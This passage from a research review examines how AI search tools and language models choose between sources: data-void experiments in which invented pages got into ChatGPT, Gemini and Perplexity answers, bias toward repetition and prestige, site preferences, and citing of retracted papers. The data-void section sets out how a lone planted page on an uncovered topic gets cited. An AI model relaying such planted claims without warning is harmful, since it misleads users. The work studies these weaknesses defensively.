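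For web pages, the evidence on format is mixed. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) analysed which pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited when it answered difficult research questions. Pages with accurate technical terms had roughly twice the odds of being retrieved, as did pages with statistics. Pages with fluent prose had lower odds. These are correlations, and pages with technical terms and statistics may have been more useful. When the researchers published invented pages with and without a set of such features, they found no significant difference in how often the pages appeared in answers. Their test could rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a smaller effect.

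### Topics with no other coverage

The invented pages in that test were part of a larger experiment on data voids, subjects on which a search finds little or nothing. Guerra and colleagues invented 56 such subjects and published a single page on each. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and another explained "algorithmic sanctuary zones". The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every subject in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

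Content from the invented pages, or a link to them, appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. As in the study by Liu and colleagues, the host made a large difference:

| Where the page was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established website | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New website, submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claims tied to recent events were the most likely to appear in the tools' answers, and conspiracy theories were the least likely. The invented page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptically worded questions, only slightly less often than in answers to neutral ones (31%).

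Data voids are hard for an AI search tool because most ways to catch a false claim depend on other documents. The tool could check an invented magnesium trial against the journal article and many other pages on magnesium and sleep. But if someone invented a supplement called "Ulvexa", the example Guerra and colleagues use, nobody else would have heard of it, so the seller's page would be the only one about it and would rank first for the name.

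The lack of coverage is evidence that a claim is false, but its strength depends on what is claimed. ThePrint reports that Perplexity gave the prevalence of bixonimania as one in 90,000, which would mean about 90,000 patients worldwide. If standard medical references cover 95% of real diseases that common, and no invented ones, finding no entry would have a likelihood ratio of 1/20. Combined with the ratio of 3 used earlier for a preprint, it would lower a 20% starting probability that the disease is real to less than 4%. A tool that ran this check could have caught bixonimania even if it missed all the jokes in the papers.

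Checking for other coverage doesn't help with something that is supposed to be new. A technique announced last week would have no other coverage whether it was real or invented, so the lack of coverage is little evidence either way. A new research finding from an unknown author is therefore harder to judge than a supposedly established disease.

There is less direct evidence that data voids are worse than other topics. Guerra and colleagues didn't test well-covered subjects, and they note that a fair comparison would be difficult because success varied so much between voids. They did attach one harmless claim to the heavily covered Epstein files, and it appeared in one of nine answers. The difference between the protocol and the junior programmers in the other experiment also suggests that data voids are worse, but it too compares only a few topics.

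An honest researcher who names a new effect also creates a data void, with one page and nothing to check it against. If AI search tools refused to cite such pages, they would hide real discoveries along with the hoaxes. A better answer would cite the page with a warning that no other source confirms it. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, only 27% of the answers that used an invented page included any warning. Warnings appeared in 41% of these answers when the question was sceptical and 16% when it was neutral, so people who had no doubts were the least likely to get one.

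## How models choose between sources that disagree

Most of the invented topics had only a few pages, all making the same claims, but searches on real questions often return pages that contradict each other, as the four documents on magnesium do. To study how models choose between such pages, researchers usually put the conflicting texts directly into the prompt. This leaves out the search system, so the results depend only on the model and on how the researchers present the texts.

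### Relevance and scientific references

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built ConflictingQA, a set of contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web paragraphs on both sides. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and told it to answer from those texts alone. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

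They then edited the "yes" paragraphs and measured the win rates again. Edits that added signs of quality people look for, such as scientific references, extra information or a more objective tone, had no effect or made the paragraph slightly less convincing. Win rates rose substantially when the edits only made the paragraph more obviously relevant, for example by adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question.

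The models were arguably right to ignore the references. A language model had added them to text that someone else wrote, so they were no evidence that the text was right. The result on relevance is more worrying, because a line announcing the topic doesn't make a page more reliable.

The five models that Wan and colleagues tested are now old. All except GPT-4 tended to favor paragraphs that closely matched the question. The models were given no web addresses or dates, so they had little chance to judge a paragraph by its source. Later experiments have changed the findings mostly by adding such information.

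### When the source has a name

Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, removed almost everything except the source. They started with 373 people, buildings, events and other entities, all fictional so that no model could know the facts from training, and made altered versions that differed in one detail. They presented the resulting 7,440 conflicting pairs as plain tables to keep writing style from influencing the result. In one pair, Sarah Kim was born in October 1986 according to one table and in August 1987 according to the other.

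Each table could carry the name of an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. The researchers asked 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to say which detail was right. They measured how far the answer moved once the sources had names:

preference for A's source = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

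Suppose a model gives 1986 a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If the table giving 1986 is then attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media user, and the probability rises to 75%, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference the model already had for 1986. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders, because many models favour either the first or the second table because of its position.

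Every model preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above both people and social media users.

All the models also tended to favour the newspaper with the larger circulation or the user with more followers. This preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just favouring bigger numbers. Academic titles had a much weaker effect, with most models slightly favouring a "Dr." or "Prof." over a "Mr." or "Ms."

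These results may not carry over to research. The researchers matched the agencies to the subject (a civil registry is the best authority on someone's date of birth), but not the newspapers or the people. A doctorate is no reason to trust someone about a stranger's birthday, so it could count for more on a question about magnesium. None of the four source types is scholarly, so the ranking doesn't show where a journal, preprint server or repository would come. (The next section covers experiments on journals and conferences.) The largest model had 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so all 13 were well short of the frontier.

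The models also had to rely on labels they could not verify. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that a message's claimed origin changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing authenticates the claim. A page falsely presented as a government report could therefore get more weight.

Models seem to be much worse at telling sources apart when the sources are real news sites. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the share of Americans who held some opinion in 1973. They then told each model that one of 132 news sites had given a different figure, and asked again. A discerning model should change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. The models, which included GPT-5, did this barely more often than chance. The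 site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither affected them much. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true figures but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

The two experiments are compatible. "Government agency" and "social media user" are obviously different kinds of source, while two news sites differ mainly in their track records, which a model must have learned in training. Judging a self-published paper by an unfamiliar author is closer to comparing two news sites, which is the harder task.

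### Stated preferences and abstention

Asking a model which source it trusts is a poor way to predict which one it will choose. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, across 15 contrasts, and compared the answers with the models' choices between tables. The stated preference was stronger than the one shown in the choices but went the same way in 139 of the 195 combinations of model and contrast, and it went the opposite way in 38. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found a similar gap when they tested 12 models, some of which preferred news sources with fewer followers.

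Models are also bad at reporting which document swayed them. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each one to check. The model named the right document for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among roughly nine documents. An AI search tool's explanation of why it sided with a preprint therefore deserves little trust.

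A model given two conflicting tables without sources has no basis for choosing between them, so the best answer is that the question can't be settled. When Schuster and colleagues offered this option, nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less. Naming the sources made little difference for most models, though choosing is more defensible when the sources are known, since a registry and an anonymous account don't deserve equal trust. The models' ranking of sources stayed much the same with this option available, so the ranking wasn't merely a result of forcing them to pick a side.

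### Repetition and agreement

The preference for government sources turned out to be fragile. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media users in three ways:

| What opposed the government table | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |
| One table, credited to both users | 6.2 |

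When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models reversed their ranking and favored it over the government source, even if both copies came from one user. When two users shared a single table, the models still favored the government source. A second user who had checked the facts independently would add evidence, but a repeated table from the same user would not. The models' rankings nonetheless depended far more on the number of copies than on the number of users.

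Repetition could even make a table with no source beat one with a source. Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. (Schuster and colleagues also developed a training method that works better, described in "Training and instructing models to assess sources".)

Exact copies are the easiest repetition to notice, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that most models discount them strongly. On the web, a preprint is more likely to be reworded in a press release, a news story and an AI-written summary. Naphade tested rewording with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 controversial questions with about nine web paragraphs each. In one experiment, on 200 questions, every paragraph opposed the model's initial answer. The model received up to ten paragraphs, which were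 either different ones from the web or rewordings of a single one.

Rewordings of the same paragraph changed the answer more often than different paragraphs did in all four models tested. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer on 69.8% of questions when shown rewordings and on 62.9% when shown different paragraphs. Different paragraphs were more persuasive when there were only one or two, and rewordings became more persuasive as the number grew. This may be because a GPT-4o model wrote the rewordings, and its prose may be clearer than text scraped from websites. The models also saw no information about sources, so they could only infer from the content that the rewordings shared an origin.

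Opposing evidence made repetition less effective. When the model started with one paragraph on each side, changing its answer took more evidence. In that case, Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to different paragraphs than to rewordings, though smaller models didn't always do so. This is a good reason for a tool to search for "magnesium no effect on sleep" as well as "magnesium sleep benefits". Paragraph order had a small effect, with Llama 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the supporting paragraph came first.

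### Copies, outlets and wording

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) separated several factors that usually occur together when a story spreads. They invented false claims about nonexistent people, attributed them to invented news outlets and asked four models whether each claim was true. Each percentage below is the share of 80 claims that a model accepted.

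| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
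| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The models couldn't have known that the claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Accepting a claim is therefore not a mistake in itself, and the useful comparison is between the rows.

Copies from one outlet had no effect on Llama 3.2, but it accepted most claims when the same text came from three outlets. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, however, the same model did respond to one user's repeated table. The model had to choose between two versions of a fact in that experiment, whereas here it had to accept or reject a single version. The effect of repetition seems to depend partly on how researchers ask the question.

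When Metales and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, answer "unsure", it labelled 11% of the claims true after one report and 59% after three copies. It looked the most sensible of the four when it had to answer yes or no, but that restriction hid much of this effect. Three copies then led it to accept claims only slightly more often than one report did, a difference that could be chance, and it rejected every claim or gave no verdict once a note explained that the copies were one source. Three different wordings led it to accept the claim every time unless a note revealed their common origin.

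Such notes are rare on the web, and it is hard to detect automatically that reworded articles come from the same source. Metales and colleagues used software that compares the wording of news articles. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced.

### Track records and shared origins in newer models

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested more recent models on short fictional scenarios in which two observers disagree. One observer had been right in seven of eight past reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records without changing anything else. A model that always sides with the observer who has the better record would change its answer every time, for an effect of 100 points. They also varied whether several reports came from separate observations or from the same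 one.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of separate observations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could tell which observer had the better record, but some made almost no use of this when choosing which one to believe. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either answer as correct, because the scenario doesn't establish what happened. Bayes' rule still favours the better observer's claim. If there are two equally likely possibilities, an observer who is right half the time provides no evidence either way, so the claim of one who is right seven times in eight has a probability of 87.5%. A model that has to choose should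 therefore choose that claim. GPT-6 Sol did so consistently, whereas the records made little difference to GPT-5.4's choices.

Despite its score of 0.7, GPT-6 Sol showed some ability to recognise a shared origin. In a simpler comparison, its choices shifted by 42 points depending on whether two messengers passed on one observation or two. Several models also handled plain repetition better than the older ones had. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the choice by 2 points, adding a second messenger for the same report by about 6, and adding a separate observation by about 59, which is roughly the right order of importance. But the scenarios included where each report came from, information that search results seldom provide.

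Telling a model to count each source only once, to prevent double counting, can make a good model worse. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models three reports from each of two sources, with enough information to calculate the exact probability of the right answer. In some cases the three reports from a source were copies, while in others their errors were independent, so each report added information.

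When the mistakes were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases and so discarded good evidence. Both models had been nearly perfect before they were given the instruction. With it, their estimates were about 21 percentage points from the exact answer (root-mean-square error), almost exactly the error that the rule itself produces. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in these cases, but did better with it when the reports were copies.

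If a second paper by the team behind the magnesium preprint measured the same 60 adults again with better equipment, it would deserve less weight than an independent trial but more than a press release. A model may well be able to weigh the paper this way, but on the web it first has to recognize that both papers describe the same people.

### Human and AI authorship labels

Labels can also change which documents a model cites. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 questions with a set of retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. They labeled each document as written by a human or a language model, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the labels swapped. Adding authorship information changed the quality of the models' citations by 3%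 to 18%.

The models favoured documents labelled as written by humans. In one test, a language model had written the document containing the answer and humans had written the others. When the labels were truthful, 45.4% of Llama 3's citations were to the right document. Swapping the labels raised this to 57.2%, and raised GPT-4's figure from 59.7% to 65.9%. The researchers found the same pattern when they labelled documents that no model had rewritten, so the label itself caused the preference.

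Changing the labels never moved the share of correct answers on the same set of questions by more than three percentage points. It mainly affected which document the models cited. A study that looked only at citations could therefore exaggerate how much a label influences what users are told, while one that looked only at answers could miss the label's effect completely.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may treat the labels differently. But Zenodo, for example, expects depositors to disclose substantial use of AI. A search tool with this bias would be less likely to cite a researcher who disclosed that use than one who concealed it.

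## How venue and reputation affect which papers models choose

Search results for research papers often show the journal or conference, the citation count, and the authors' names and universities. A model choosing between papers can rely on these details instead of the papers' content. Researchers can measure how much the details affect its choice by changing them and keeping the content the same.

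### Swapping and inflating papers' records

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, collected 1,250 computer science papers on 25 topics and wrote 250 questions about them. For each question, they gave a model ten papers and asked it to recommend the one that best addressed the question. The model saw each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and citation count, along with the authors' affiliations and h-indices. (An author with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

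Every list came in three versions, with the same titles and abstracts in the same order:

- In the original version, every paper had its real record.
- In the swapped version, high-ranking and low-ranking papers traded records. One paper from a leading conference, with 767 citations, took on the record of a paper from a much less prestigious publication, with 60.
- In the inflated version, middling papers received better records. For one of them, the highest h-index among its authors rose from 4 to 77 and its citations from 22 to 110.

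Across eight models, 39.2% of recommendations changed after the swaps and 21.7% after the inflation.

| Model | Choices that changed after swaps | Choices that changed after inflation | How often the model chose an inflated paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 24.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 24.9% |
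| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 29.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 28.3% |

The first three are commercial models, which the researchers ran without extended reasoning, and the other five are small open-weight models. GPT-4o mini, a smaller commercial model tested separately, changed 37.6% of its choices after swaps. This suggests that the stronger models did better because they were more capable, not because they were commercial. Results also varied by subject, with swaps changing 57.8% of choices on text summarization but 15.7% on attention mechanisms.

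Picking at random would have selected an inflated paper about 25.6% of the time, so inflation gave these papers no advantage over the rest of the list with GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even a rate close to chance may be a small improvement, because middling papers with their real records made up 30% of each list but received only 20.8% of all recommendations. Jinadu and colleagues don't report how often each model chose the same papers before the inflation.

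### How many choices would have changed anyway

Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently. Jinadu and colleagues left this randomness at each provider's default setting and don't report running any list twice with nothing altered. They attribute every change to the altered records, but an unknown share of the 39.2% would have changed anyway.

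Their other figures set rough limits on that share. Chance should change about as many choices in the swapped lists as in the inflated ones, so it can't explain much more than the 21.7% that changed after inflation. The papers with the best real records received 52.1% of recommendations in the original lists and 32.5% after the swaps. Chance wouldn't consistently favour one group of papers, so the altered records must account for that drop of almost 20 percentage points. The swaps themselves therefore changed between about 20% and 39% of choices, which is a large effect even at the lower end.

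The evidence on inflation is weaker. Inflation reduced the top papers' share only from 52.1% to 49.1%, so most of the changes in the models' choices could be due to chance. Some probably weren't, because 68.2% of the changed choices went to a paper with a higher overall prestige score. After swaps, only 40.9% did, which is odd if models favor prestigious papers. Jinadu and colleagues suggest that swapping records scatters the choices across the list.

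The missing control also makes the ranking of models less certain. An erratic model would change many of its choices even if prestige had no effect on them, which could explain part of Llama 3.1's 63.2%.

### Which parts of a record count most

To find out which details matter, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot with three of the small models. Each list contained the same title and abstract ten times, with ten different records. The researchers then estimated how strongly each detail predicted the model's choice and scaled the results to add up to 1:

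| Detail | Weight |
|---|---|
| Venue | 0.353 |
| Median h-index of the authors | 0.292 |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.187 |
| Citations | 0.137 |
| Affiliation | 0.031 |

These weights only compare the details with one another, so venue's 35% doesn't mean that it decided 35% of the choices. All five details together predicted the choices poorly, with a McFadden R² of 0.033 (0 means no help in predicting the choices, and 1 means perfect prediction). Because the content was identical, the remaining variation presumably came from each copy's position in the list and from chance. None of the commercial models took part in the pilot, so they may weigh the details differently.

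The venue result is relevant to preprints because arXiv scored lowest on the venue scale, at 0.15, while top conferences and journals scored 1. But the scale combines peer review with prestige, so a model that chose papers only by the prestige of their venue would also favour a top conference over arXiv.

The near-zero weight for affiliation conflicts with a common view that famous institutions sway models. Jinadu and colleagues attribute this view to *Prestige over merit* (2025), in which models acted as reviewers for a leading science journal and scored manuscripts from 1 to 100. Both could be right, because the reviewing prompt named the author and institution but gave no h-index or citation count. A famous university may matter when the model has few other clues to an author's reputation, but add little once the model can see the author's h-index.

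### Instructions to ignore prestige

The 39.2% figure is an average over three sets of instructions. Swaps changed 44.2% of choices with a neutral request for the best paper, which is closest to what an ordinary user would write.

The rate fell to 41.9% under a mild instruction to judge only technical contribution, methodology and relevance, and to disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citations. That drop could be due to chance. The rate fell to 31.4% under a stronger instruction, labelled as critical, to ignore all signs of prestige and judge only the abstract.

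The mild instruction seemed to backfire on the three commercial models. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 21.2% to 26.0%, Gemini's from 27.6% to 32.0% and Claude's from 26.4% to 28.8%. No single increase was statistically significant, but the three together were. One possible reason is that the mild instruction didn't mention venue, the detail that had the most weight in the pilot. A model that stops using citations and h-indices may rely more on venue. The strong instruction did mention venue, and it lowered the rate for all eight models.

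Neither instruction had much effect when records were inflated. Even the strong one only reduced the share of changed choices from 21.8% to 21.0%. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that instructions help models resist swapped records but not inflated ones. Another explanation is that most of the changes after inflation were random, so no instruction about prestige could have prevented them. In that case, the 31.4% that remained after swaps would also be largely random, and the strong instruction would have worked much better than it appears to.

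The instructions changed the models' explanations more than their choices. With the neutral request, 31.6% of explanations mentioned citations, impact or something similar, compared with 7.6% with the strong instruction. These counts also include words such as "recent", which has little to do with prestige. An explanation that doesn't mention prestige is weak evidence that prestige played no part in the choice. Naphade's models similarly usually failed to identify the document that had influenced them.

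### Preferred websites in live search

In the prestige experiment, the researchers chose the papers and typed out their records. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) instead let 12 models search the live web and select from up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a web address. Of the 4,822 requests, 2,536 were for research papers and the rest were for products or hotels.

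Some sites have better results, so the researchers compared only results that met the same requirements. For a request about a dataset of database queries, a result might have to be a dataset and cover a particular set of tables. A separate model checked each requirement without seeing where the result came from. The researchers also rotated every list so that each result appeared once in each position.

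They used these comparisons to calculate a score for each site. A score of +10 means a model would select a result from that site 10 percentage points more often than an equally suitable result from an average site. The table gives scores for 10 of the 20 sites that appeared most often in the searches for papers.

| Site | What it mainly holds | Average score | Range across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
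| ACL Anthology | Reviewed papers on language technology | +30 | +16 to +47 |
| PMLR | Reviewed papers on machine learning | +29 | +16 to +46 |
| arXiv | Preprints | +26 | +16 to +34 |
| MDPI | Journal articles | +17 | +7 to +24 |
| US National Institutes of Health | PubMed and PubMed Central | +12 | +2 to +21 |
| GitHub Pages | Personal and project websites | +11 | +8 to +17 |
| ScienceDirect | Journal articles | +9 | −1 to +18 |
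| ResearchGate | Papers that researchers upload | 0 | −11 to +19 |
| Medium | Blog posts | −16 | −26 to −5 |
| Reddit | Forum discussions | −28 | −38 to −21 |

All 12 models preferred arXiv to ScienceDirect, which belongs to one of the largest journal publishers, so they don't seem to penalise preprint servers as such. The subject probably explains much of this preference, because the requests that Song and colleagues print are about machine learning, where researchers routinely post papers on arXiv. A request about magnesium could produce a very different ranking. The 20 sites don't include medRxiv, bioRxiv, SSRN or Zenodo.

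The low scores for Medium and Reddit are partly a product of the method. The model that listed the requirements was told never to include "is a paper", on the assumption that every answer is one. But a web search also returns blog posts and videos, so a Medium post that explains a method can match the original paper on every listed requirement. A model asked for papers is still right to prefer arXiv.

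Song and colleagues next looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. Models selected the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a site they preferred and the better one came from a site they tended to avoid. When the sites were reversed, they selected the worse result only 2% of the time. When neither site was preferred or avoided, they selected it 19% of the time. These figures are medians across all three kinds of request. For papers alone, the medians were about 65%, 2% and 18%.

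The site's name doesn't explain all of the difference between 68% and 2%. The worse result may have had a clearer snippet, or been a paper when the better one was a forum thread.

### The effect of the address alone

Song and colleagues tested how a site's name affects its score, separately from its content. They hid the web addresses and removed site names from the text, then restored both. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by an average of 5.9. Most of this change came from the address alone, so a tool that removed site names from snippets but kept the links would do little to reduce the effect.

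In the second experiment, the models chose between two equally suitable results, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. The researchers then swapped the addresses without changing the text. When the results were papers, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same text 57% of the time under the preferred address and 43% under the avoided one. Across the 12 models, this difference ranged from 9 to 21 percentage points for papers and from 19 to 65 for products.

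This is the study's best evidence that the address itself affects which papers models choose. It also suggests the effect is much smaller than the comparison between 68% and 2% implies.

Models seem to give more weight to the site a result comes from when other information is missing. In an experiment with products whose descriptions gave no price, one model chose a T-shirt set from Walmart over a similar one from eBay because Walmart usually has low prices. Adding the same price to both descriptions reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Snippets of research papers also leave out details, such as sample size and review status, and models could be inferring them from the site's name in the same way.

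Instructions had mixed results here too. Telling the models that a shop's address has no relation to its prices made almost no difference. Telling them that the less favoured shop is usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this just replaces one assumption with another. Song and colleagues tested these instructions only on shopping. (They also showed that training can create or remove such preferences, which "Training and instructing models to assess sources" covers.)

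### Matching the venue to the subject

Khan and colleagues found that models are more likely to choose a paper labelled with a leading journal's name when the paper is in that journal's field, as a sensible reader would be. They took several recent papers, rewrote each title and abstract in two versions with the same content, and labelled each version with one of 50 leading journals and conferences. Models then chose one version for a university reading list. They chose the version labelled New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the paper was about medicine, but only 19% when it was about computer vision.

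The exceptions included two broad journals, PNAS and Nature Human Behaviour, which ranked highly in every field. Symmetry, a physics and mathematics journal, also ranked above a specialist workshop on machine translation for papers on computational linguistics. Khan and colleagues suggest that models may be responding to general prestige or may have limited information about some venues.

When the researchers replaced each venue's name with its h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite the venue's recent work, the models consistently favoured higher numbers. Telling the models to set aside preconceptions about sources did little to reduce their source preferences and sometimes strengthened them. The researchers tried that instruction only on news articles, so it may work differently for papers.

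None of the 50 venues was a preprint server, so the experiment can't show how a model would treat the same abstract from NEJM and from medRxiv.

### The untested label

No published experiment, at least in computer science, seems to have changed only whether a paper is labelled "preprint" or "peer-reviewed" and measured the effect on a model's choice. This gap is surprising because those labels are the most direct way for a page to state its review status. The experiments above all change a name, which carries other associations. A model may favour a famous conference for its strict review, its reputation or the quality of the papers it attracts.

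A good, inexpensive test would be to show a model the abstract of the magnesium trial with one of two notes, "preprint, not peer-reviewed" or "published in a peer-reviewed journal", without naming the server or the journal. Researchers should run each version several times to measure how much the answers vary by chance, and ask how probable it is that magnesium works instead of asking for a choice. They could then compare the difference between the two versions' answers with how much peer review should change the estimate.

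### Bias or sensible inference

Jinadu and colleagues count any reliance on prestige in their experiment as bias, because the user asked for relevance and the model let prestige change its choice without disclosing it. They would not count it as bias if the user had asked for highly cited work. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether source preferences are desirable, noting that they could lead people to high-quality sources in some settings and hinder unbiased discovery in others.

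Judging papers partly by venue is arguably sensible. An abstract rarely shows whether the authors handled their data properly, so the judgement of reviewers who read the whole paper is useful evidence. The models also had no way to know that the records were false. Many of the questions asked for more than relevance. One asked for the "most reliable" ways to explain a model's decisions, and a paper's venue has some bearing on whether its claims are reliable.

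A preference for certain sites can also reflect real differences between them. Song and colleagues found that the sites that models preferred tended to return results that met more of the user's requirements. Among each model's 20 most frequent sites, the correlation between preference and requirements met was 0.68 for papers.

The number of changed choices is also a poor measure of how much weight a model gives to prestige. Suppose two papers disagree, their abstracts are equally convincing, and the venue makes one of them 55% likely to be right. A model that can recommend only one should always choose that paper, and should always switch if the venues are swapped. Its change rate would be 100%, even though the venue deserves very little weight. The rate measures how often the venue decided the choice, which depends heavily on how close the papers were otherwise.

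A user who tells a model to ignore prestige may be looking for overlooked work. If the model still favours prestigious papers, it fails to do what the user asked, even if its inference would otherwise be reasonable. Because the control is missing, it is impossible to tell how often this happened.

The h-index is also a questionable guide to a single paper. It grows over a career, so a careful newcomer will have a low one. It also overlaps with venue and citations, because a prestigious venue attracts readers, who cite the paper, which can raise its authors' h-indices. A model that treats venue, citations and h-index as separate evidence counts part of the same reputation several times.

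Prestige could also become less informative if AI search tools widely rely on it. If the tools recommend well-known authors, researchers who use them will cite those authors more, and the higher citation counts will lead the tools to recommend them even more. This may already be happening. Zhao and colleagues found suggestive evidence that papers with invented references, whose authors probably used AI to find literature, also disproportionately cite prominent authors in their genuine references. People may also favour famous authors and universities, though studies of human reviewers have had mixed results.

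Relying on venue is reasonable when a model has only an abstract and the user wants to know what to believe. It is much less reasonable when the user wants the most relevant paper, or when the model could open the paper and check. A tool could choose papers for their relevance, then use the venue to decide how confidently to state their findings. The re-analysis of magnesium trials would then appear in the answer with a note that nobody has reviewed it, instead of being left out in favor of a less relevant paper from a famous journal.

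## Checking a paper's status and content

An AI search tool can assess a paper without relying on its venue or its authors' reputation. It can look up whether a journal has retracted the paper or published a later version, and it can read the text for mistakes. The lookup is quick and cheap, but free AI tools often seem to skip it.

### Retracted papers in AI answers

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article, and they asked whether it had been retracted and why. They counted an answer as wrong if it called the article "controversial" without mentioning the retraction.

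| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Articles that appeared in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The first column is a strict measure, because a tool with an 88% chance of getting each question right, independent of the others, would answer all five correctly for only about 8 of the 15 articles. The second column is lenient, because a tool that never found the article also avoided citing it.

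The bottom three tools are made for researchers, so their results are the most surprising. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on databases that miss recent retractions. The tools may also find the retracted article more often because they concentrate on papers. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a similar problem in a test of three models with questions about 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o was the best at identifying the paper behind each question, and it based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted work, compared with one for DeepSeek. Better search can therefore lead a tool to use more retracted work if it doesn't check whether the papers it finds have been retracted.

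Models that can't search have to rely on memory, and their memory of retractions is poor. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. When the models did recognise a retraction, they usually got the reason for it partly or completely wrong.

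Thelwall also asked about 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, and only about 0.06% of the models' usable answers were false reports of a retraction. Comparing these results with those for retracted articles gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 260 for a "yes". If one paper in 1,000 has been retracted, a "yes" raises the probability to about 21%, which is a good reason to look the paper up. A "no" provides almost no reassurance, because its ratio is roughly 0.85.

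The comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" in their titles. When given the full text, the models detected the retraction in eight of nine cases. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that models can use a retraction label if the tool gives them one.

### Looking up a retraction

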